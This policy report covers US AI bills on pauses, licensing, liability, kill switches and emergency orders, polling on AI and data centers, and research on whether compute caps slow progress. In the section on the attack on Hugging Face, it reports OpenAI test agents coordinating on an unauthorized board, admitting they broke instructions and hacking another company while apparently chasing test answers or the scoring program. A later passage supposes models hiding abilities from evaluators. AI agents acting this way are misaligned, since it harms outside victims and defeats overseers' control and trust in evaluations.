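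A license goes further than a test because an official can refuse to grant it. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a licensing system for models of 10^25 operations or more once its pause ended, with up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations of certain provisions. Another idea among Democrats, according to the National Law Review, is to charter AI companies as the federal government charters banks. Registration is much weaker. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, with penalties of $1,000 and $10,000 a day respectively. The statement covers names, addresses and owners, and neither text lets officials reject a company because its models are dangerous.

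Congress could also leave developers free to act but make them pay for the harm they cause. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer whose system did something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are revising an AI bill from 2023, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that their drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the damage it might cause. It deters less in the case that worries supporters of a pause, because a company that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full.

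### Orders to shut a system down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. It would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use them. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

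The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power by companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Several AI safety groups, including the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill, according to Asianet Newsable.

Read literally, the revenue test excludes the newest models. A model released in January has earned nothing in the previous year, so the bill would not cover it when people know least about it, unless "technology" means the company's whole product line. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill, but that breach began in a test. The bill might still cover it, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. Timing probably explains the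 gap. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and could fix the revenue test then, but changing the exclusion for testing would require an amendment.

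The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a broader power than the Kill Switch Act, which requires that an incident has already occurred. The Secretary could act on an imminent catastrophic risk, and could also suspend a model's development or internal use, including a training run. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a fresh finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

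Neither power reaches other people's copies of a model whose parameters are already public.

### What the executive branch has done

President Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates. In early June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, which Broadband Breakfast describes as a scaled-back order that retreated from stricter oversight of the industry. On September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble the requirements in Illinois, but the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and companies that did not sign have no obligations under it.

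The same administration has also intervened more forcefully than any of the state laws would allow. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Kill Switch Act's sponsors, as reported by Asianet Newsable, the department used export controls because the models were so capable at cyber operations. So the government can already restrict some models without a new law, and it based these restrictions on the models' capabilities rather than the compute they had used. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they lack the written findings, deadlines and hearings that the FRONTIER Act would require. Trahan's summary describes that Act's emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act would therefore give the government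 clearer authority to restrict models, but it might also end this improvised use of export controls.

### Which developers the triggers catch

The triggers in these laws and bills are compute, cost, revenue and capability. The table applies them to five imaginary developers that offer any products they have in both the United States and Europe. The market leader and the open-model publisher have each spent over $10 billion on AI in three years.

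| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: 5 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion in AI revenue | Covered | All duties | Covered | All duties | Covered |
| Open-model publisher: 2 × 10^26, $20 billion in revenue from other business | Covered | All duties | Covered | All duties | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no product: 2 × 10^26, no revenue | Not covered | Incident reports, except in New York | Covered | Incident reports and emergency orders | Not covered |
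| Efficient rival: 3 × 10^25, $2 billion in AI revenue | Covered | None | Not covered | None | Probably not covered |
| Biology laboratory: specialized model, 10^23 | Not covered | None | Not covered | None | Not covered |

The most worrying gap is that a well-funded laboratory could train one of the most powerful models in the world, sell nothing and never have to write a safety plan under the state laws. Officials can verify revenue from a company's accounts, and a revenue trigger spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue measures commercial success rather than danger. New York originally defined large developers by their compute, before the amendment replaced that test with revenue. The FRONTIER Act also counts AI spending, but it covers only companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds.

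A cost trigger alone would cover this laboratory, but the Kill Switch Act combines it with a revenue test. How much compute $100 million buys depends on the price of cloud computing. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the sum pays for 40 million hours, or about 6 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization, which is between the European and American thresholds. As chips become cheaper, the same sum will pay for more operations. A cost trigger will therefore still apply to the biggest spenders, but in a few years it could miss a model just as powerful as one it covers today.

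The efficient rival shows why it matters whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, more of the dangerous ones will fall below the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct because, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out, the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. S. 2938 allows changes in either direction, but only if Congress approves them. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department could change the definitions on its own every year. That is more flexible, but it also makes it easier for an administration friendly to the companies to exempt them.

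A capability trigger regulates models for the dangerous things they can do. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if it is as capable as models above that threshold, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. But officials can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then a company may already be using it internally. The European rule also doesn't cover the biology laboratory's model, because it isn't general-purpose. The most sensible design is probably a compute threshold that applies from the start of training, plus a power to add smaller models that tests show to be dangerous.

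### Duties or a pause

People who prefer duties to the pause at 10^25 operations argue that most models above that line will never cause a catastrophe, so a pause would give up their benefits to stop the few dangerous ones. Audits and tests would show which models are dangerous, and the government could then restrict those. The results would also give Congress evidence to base later rules on, which is the stated purpose of S. 2938. If the danger turned out to be small, companies would have lost some time and money on paperwork.

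Supporters of a pause reply that an audit does not stop a dangerous training run. A company with 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so it could finish six such runs between half-yearly reports and twelve between annual audits. Many duties also apply only when a company releases a model, which is too late if the model escapes or helps someone steal it during development.

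The reply is convincing against the state laws. In Illinois, a company could comply with every requirement, describe a serious risk in its published report and continue training. The reply is weaker against the FRONTIER Act. Under that act, a licensed assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then stop the training run. But this would work only if the assessor recognized the danger in time and the Secretary were willing to act.

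The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can recognize a dangerous model before it does harm. If evaluators can, duties backed by an emergency power would prevent most of the harm that a pause would prevent, while giving up much less. If models can hide their abilities from the people who test them, a clean audit is weak evidence of safety. A pause stops every run above the threshold, so it doesn't depend on tests to show that a particular model is dangerous.

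## Why have politicians started to propose these measures?

More than a thousand business leaders and researchers asked for a pause in AI development in March 2023, but Congress passed no law requiring one. Sanders introduced the data-center moratorium three years later, after rising electricity bills had made data centers an election issue. He announced the ban on superintelligence in September 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI found that its own agents had broken into another company.

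### From an open letter to a bill

The 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The signers worried about propaganda, the automation of jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". They included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who now heads xAI, one of the companies that would have to stop training such systems during a pause.

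In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could do so safely and the public strongly supported it. The Sanders–Casar bill combines the two requests, but its ban is stricter than the statement's because it would remain in place even if scientists reached such a consensus.

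Data centers meanwhile became unpopular because voters blamed them for higher electricity bills. Fortune (2025) credits this anger with helping Democrats win Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025. In New Jersey, about 6 in 10 voters called their utility bills a major problem, according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025).

It is less clear whether the anger changed how people voted. In a CBS News (2025) exit poll, New Jersey voters who called electricity a major problem preferred the Republican, who lost. Fortune (2025) cautioned the day after the election that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind.

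Candidates treated public anger over data centers as an election issue. By August 2026, politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from projects their leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

### The attack on Hugging Face

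OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. An agent is a model that carries out many steps on its own, such as running programs and sending messages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios reports that the agents acknowledged in their messages that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

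Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios reports that they were looking for answers to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scoring program worked. In both accounts, nobody had told the agents to attack, and the break-in grew out of an ordinary task.

OpenAI also failed to notice the intrusion in time. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged serious lapses of their own, according to Common Dreams. After the intrusion, legislators could no longer dismiss warnings about loss of control as predictions, because there was a real victim and a leading company had been unable to contain its own systems.

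People inside the industry then warned of the dangers themselves. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still works there, estimated the chance of AI doing so within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.

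On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI may have chosen to promise access for evaluators because a company can grant it without anyone else's agreement.

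### What the sponsors cite

The moratorium bill in the U.S. Congress dates from March 2026, so it could not mention the attack. It opens with findings, which set out the reasons for the bill and list ten prominent people and what they have predicted or done. Six of the ten entries are about jobs. For example, Jim Farley, the head of Ford, expects AI to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Only Hinton's entry gives a probability of extinction, which he puts at 10 to 20%. The entry for Zuckerberg is the only one about electricity, and it describes a data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much as New Orleans. The bill also states how many billions of dollars five of the ten people own.

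Other findings cover calls for regulation or a pause, and quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. They also quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as being open to a slowdown if other countries joined. The sponsors wrote the moratorium itself to begin whether or not any other country acted.

Loss of control is much more prominent in the case for the superintelligence ban. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill on September 3, and argued that the companies' leaders admit they are losing control. Amodei's essay appeared nine days later, so Sanders could not have been responding to it. Casar said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He had led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and complained that the companies left most of his questions unanswered.

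Both bills rely heavily on AI executives' statements about their own products. These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because an executive who calls his technology dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Axios notes that some critics see predictions of doom as another form of hype and would rather focus on the harm AI does now. The attack is better evidence because it actually happened and embarrassed OpenAI.

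### Different fears lead to different policies

Fear of losing control of AI is the motive that leads most directly to a limit on training. In a Senate speech in December, Sanders called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he is right, sharing the profits more fairly or lowering power bills would not reduce that risk.

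Many more people worry about work. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The share was 61% among Democrats and 47% among Republicans. A pause would do little for a worker whose employer replaces him with a model already on sale. Retraining or a share of the gains would help him more.

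A state could also address concerns about utility bills more narrowly, by making data centers pay for their own power lines and generation. Residents who cared only about their bills would then have no reason to object to the data centers, and companies could still train models of any size.

Nearly all the speeches express distrust of large technology companies. Sanders says the future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why Congress had to pass laws. This message fits a broader public mood. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* found that 64% of Americans think the country is rigged for the elite. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for such debates.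 Politicians can use this distrust to justify almost any restriction on the companies, including ones that have no bearing on catastrophic risk.

Politicians use rivalry with China mostly as an argument against limits, but it also leads some to support export controls. Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas wants stronger controls to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk. He could hold that view and still oppose any limit on American companies.

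Politicians also want to win elections. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the Texas Republicans Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton "abruptly switched their views" on data centers as the backlash grew. Abbott had promised to make Texas the center of AI development, but then said the state would stop issuing permits. Sanders, by contrast, proposed his moratorium when AI still ranked low among voters' concerns, so conviction is a better explanation in his case. Voters have some reason to trust early supporters more, because a politician who follows the polls may change sides again.

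### Why parts of the left and right agree

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, have both called for federal action on AI and campaigned against data centers. Both oppose the large technology companies and object to a few executives making decisions that affect everyone.

The case against data centers is easy to make in conservative terms. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), attacks their "unchecked rollout" and blames Trump's own executive order of July 2025 for speeding it up. A rural landowner can object to a federal policy that favors a distant corporation without having a view on superintelligence.

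The agreement is much weaker on pausing AI development. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 40% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one. Yet about 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and only 27% preferred a pause. An alliance of Sanders and Bannon voters might therefore block a data center in a particular county but disagree on a national limit on training.

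### What the opponents say

Trump's main argument is that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also sees AI as driving the stock market. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence and that "only foolish leadership" would refuse the riches. Because he disputes the danger as well as the remedy, evidence about China alone would probably not change his mind.

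Some Republicans take the danger more seriously but still put competition first. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged concerns about AI but said the country must keep innovating so it does not "fall behind China", according to MeriTalk. Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point.

Josh Hawley prefers to make companies pay for the damage their AI causes if they designed it recklessly. He told the same hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened human existence, but that an AI agent is "a product" and its maker should be liable for it on those terms. He accused the executives of asking for an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing their own rules. On this view, a company that warns of the end of the world can describe its product as out of control and avoid responsibility for what it does. Hawley is also suspicious of the kind of coordination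 among companies that Amodei proposed, because competitors who agree to slow down might also agree on other things.

His proposal would also let prosecutors bring criminal charges against a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The threat of prosecution could deter even a company that could never pay for the damage. But the penalty depends on what the company knew, so a company that avoided testing its agents might be harder to convict. The federal tests in Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would largely solve this problem.

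### What voters told pollsters

Nazzaro and Frazin report that in the NBC News exit poll for the 2026 election, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. The combined share was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, according to MeriTalk. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, as NDTV Profit reports, and 76% would oppose a new data center in their community.

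Polls from the two months before the election had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute. *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (TechRadar, 2026) covers a New York Times/Siena poll, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) covers a poll that ABC News conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports results from the polling project Navigator Research.

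| Poll | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to September 20, 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Times/Siena, in TechRadar | Early September, 1,503 likely voters | Building AI data centers in the US | 61% oppose, 34% support |
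| Post/Ipsos, in ABC News | October, adults | Risk of human extinction from AI | 33% call it high |
| Navigator, in Boudreau | September, adults | Policy priorities | 16% name AI |

The majority in the AP-NORC poll is too large to be explained by the margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Most supporters of both parties answered "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Neither party has gained much trust from this concern. When asked who would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

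Support falls as proposals become more drastic. In the Times/Siena poll, 61% opposed building data centers but only 38% supported banning all further construction, so at least 23% of voters opposed construction but did not support a ban. A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults from September 16–18 also found that respondents preferred slowing AI to stopping it, according to the full title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

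### How question wording affects the answers

People know little about data centers, so poll results depend heavily on how the question describes them. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) told respondents that a data center powers the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth and streaming. After hearing this, 49% favored having one in their community and 40% opposed it. The description did not mention AI, water or electricity bills.

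Advocacy groups have tested favorable descriptions of data centers too. In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), a web survey of 5,428 people, voters supported data centers "powered by clean energy" by a margin of 25 points. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that net support rose by 31 points when voters were told that modern data centers recycle their water. These respondents heard one favorable claim without a rebuttal. Voters in a real campaign would hear both sides, and the exit poll suggests that the industry's side did not persuade them.

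Agreement bias also inflates results from agree-or-disagree questions, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) used this format in December 2025 with 1,800 registered voters, and 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. The bias was probably small in this case, because the ABC poll asked people to rate the risk instead, and 65% still saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. AP-NORC's question about speed largely avoids the problem, because respondents could choose "too fast", "too slow" or "about right".

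Few of the poll questions describe the downsides of caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. These majorities are large, but it is hard to oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly". Respondents also chose without being told how far the country might fall behind, or what they might lose in medical progress or retirement savings.

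In the CBS poll, most respondents wanted AI development to slow down, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too, but if the United States slowed down alone, many of these people would have to give up one of their wishes, and we can't tell from the polls which one. CNBC's question is more useful because it offers a realistic alternative to a pause, letting companies continue while Congress writes rules. The result for MAGA supporters suggests that many people who are uneasy about AI would take the milder option, though other voters are probably more willing to pause.

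### Data centers or superintelligence?

People who oppose data centers mostly object to the centers themselves rather than to AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) draws on an August 2026 survey in which researchers asked a national sample of 1,000 adults to explain their views on local data centers in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Results were similar in the Times/Siena poll, where 32% named water or the environment as their biggest worry and 18% named distrust or dislike of AI.

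The timing supports this reading. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, the share of Americans against new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while their views of AI and their demand for regulation barely changed. The later survey ran from June 16 to July 19, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was nearly over when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and it ended before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. The attack therefore cannot have caused this rise, although it may have added to opposition later.

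The two attitudes are still connected. In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Some people may object to a data center partly because it will be used for AI, but mention its water use because that is easier to explain to a pollster.

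Poll questions about superintelligence itself are rarer. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But the ABC poll suggests that most people worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. While 33% saw a high risk of extinction, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. A third of the population is still a large share for a fear that few politicians mentioned until recently. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans, so a campaign built on extinction alone would start with a partisan gap.

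Nazzaro and Frazin report that the NBC exit poll question was about data centers, while MeriTalk reports that it covered both AI and data centers. If MeriTalk is right, a voter angry about a new power line and a voter afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. The 56% does not measure support for a limit on training.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Opinions on an issue affect elections only if voters give the issue weight when choosing a candidate, and AI carried little weight at the start of 2026. In March, it ranked 30th of 40 issues by importance in a Blue Rose Research survey, though it was rising faster than any other. By September, 16% of people in the Navigator poll named AI as a priority, more than double the share in December, but the cost of living and jobs were still far ahead.

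The exit poll's 56% can't be compared directly with Navigator's 16% because the two questions measure different things. Navigator asked people to name their priorities, while exit poll respondents rated how much this particular issue mattered and could call several issues crucial. When CNN asked for a single top concern, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Health care, foreign policy and crime made up the rest, so AI was apparently not on the list, and the poll doesn't measure how many voters would have put it first.

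Like NBC, CBS News found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but it adds that they were not the most important issue. CBS News (2026) attributes the election result mainly to the economy and to disapproval of Trump. People who already planned to vote against the president's party could easily have added data centers as another reason. An exit poll cannot measure how many votes the issue changed, because that would require knowing how the same people would have voted without it.

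## Would limiting compute reduce the danger?

A limit on compute makes a catastrophe less likely only if three things are true. AI systems must improve more slowly when developers have less compute. The delay must be long enough for researchers to learn how to control the systems and for legislators to write rules. And that work must make later systems safer. Researchers have studied the first condition in some detail, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

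### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

More training compute makes models better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released almost two and a half years later, scores 2.65. Among models that a developer built in the same way, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer restricted to a tenth of its planned compute would therefore produce a noticeably weaker model.

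However, developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less compute by improving the network's design, the training procedure and the data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of about 3 a year. The 2025 study found a factor of 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how its author averaged the results. MIRI campaigns for an international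 halt to advanced AI development.

If the compute required for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 12 × log(10) ÷ log(r) months. The table applies this formula to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today and to one that needs 5 × 10^26.

| Source | Fall per year | Months until 10^26 becomes 10^25 | Months until 5 × 10^26 becomes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 25 | 43 |
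| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 15 | 26 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 | 17 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 | 11 |

The last column roughly matches the situation of a leading company under the Sanders–Casar pause. If the company had already trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and now had to stay below 10^25, its new models would be worse than its old ones until better methods made up for the fiftyfold cut in compute. At these rates, the pause would hold back the best models for between one and three and a half years, if it lasted that long.

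The exact numbers are unreliable. The 2025 study had enough data to estimate the effect of compute for only three families of models, and its estimates of the efficiency gain ranged from 1 to 50 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how noisy such estimates can be by comparing two models. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute and came out a month later. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of over 200 million a year. The article's author, who worked on some of the other estimates, guesses 10 times a year and puts 80% odds on a figure between 2 and 50.

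The MIRI figures are also narrower than the others because they measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once another developer has reached it. Developers catching up often have help from the leader's published ideas or its model's outputs. This rate is the right one for predicting when a small group could build today's best model, but it probably exaggerates how fast anyone could go beyond that model without more compute.

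### Does research on algorithms need compute too?

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that the best models have improved by 0.55 points a year and would still improve by about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed constant. By these estimates, stopping the growth of training runs would cut the pace of progress by a little under half. This assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the usual rate. They need compute to find them, so a limit that also slowed their search would reduce the pace further.

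At three AI developers, experiments and other development work account for most of the spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. These figures are shares of spending, and chips stand idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations.

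A limit on a company's total compute would therefore leave it less compute for experiments. A cap on the size of each training run might instead lead to more experiments, because the company could use the compute it saved to run them below the cap. It would then have both the spare compute and a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute, and such methods make the cap less effective.

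Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each one took to develop. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips each. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His estimates cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale.

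Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a conclusion more favorable to limits. They trained small language models with and without various improvements to measure how much compute each saved. Together, the improvements they tested saved less than a factor of 10, whereas the 2024 estimate implied a factor of 22,000 over eleven years. They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

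In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the two changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They infer that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI also points out that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily.

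These two findings are compatible. According to Barnett, the experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. A cap of 10^25 operations is 250,000 times higher, so it would not have prevented anyone from inventing the transformer, but it would have limited how much they gained from it, because the gains grow with scale. A cap might also make it harder to know which inventions are worth pursuing. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

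*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long the delays could be. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes half the time. In its model, compute is the only input to research on algorithms, and if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. OpenAI's forecasts at the time showed its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI systems would complete month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. If compute stopped growing, algorithms in this model would still improve, but each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last.

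These delays would be shorter if extra researchers could make up for missing compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this using the wages, staff and computing costs of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace another and close to 0 when it cannot. They got 2.58 when they used raw compute, and about 0 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best models. They had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so we can't tell from the data which estimate is right.

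The answer will matter more as AI systems do more of the research themselves, because a company can then multiply its researchers by copying software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster, so that limits on hardware no longer restrain them. According to the Epoch AI article, a shortage of compute will probably prevent the most extreme version, but there is still about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would then take 10^21, which a single H100 chip could perform in a month, so limits on data centers or training runs would be of little use.

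A government could detect such an acceleration, though not very reliably. In simulations, the method of Ho and colleagues (2025) detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

### What a training threshold misses

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a model that outperformed its predecessor with less training compute. On the 2025 scale it scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's normal progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats this as an exception, because OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each generation. Still, a regulator who had ranked the two models by compute would have worried more about GPT-4.5, the less capable model.

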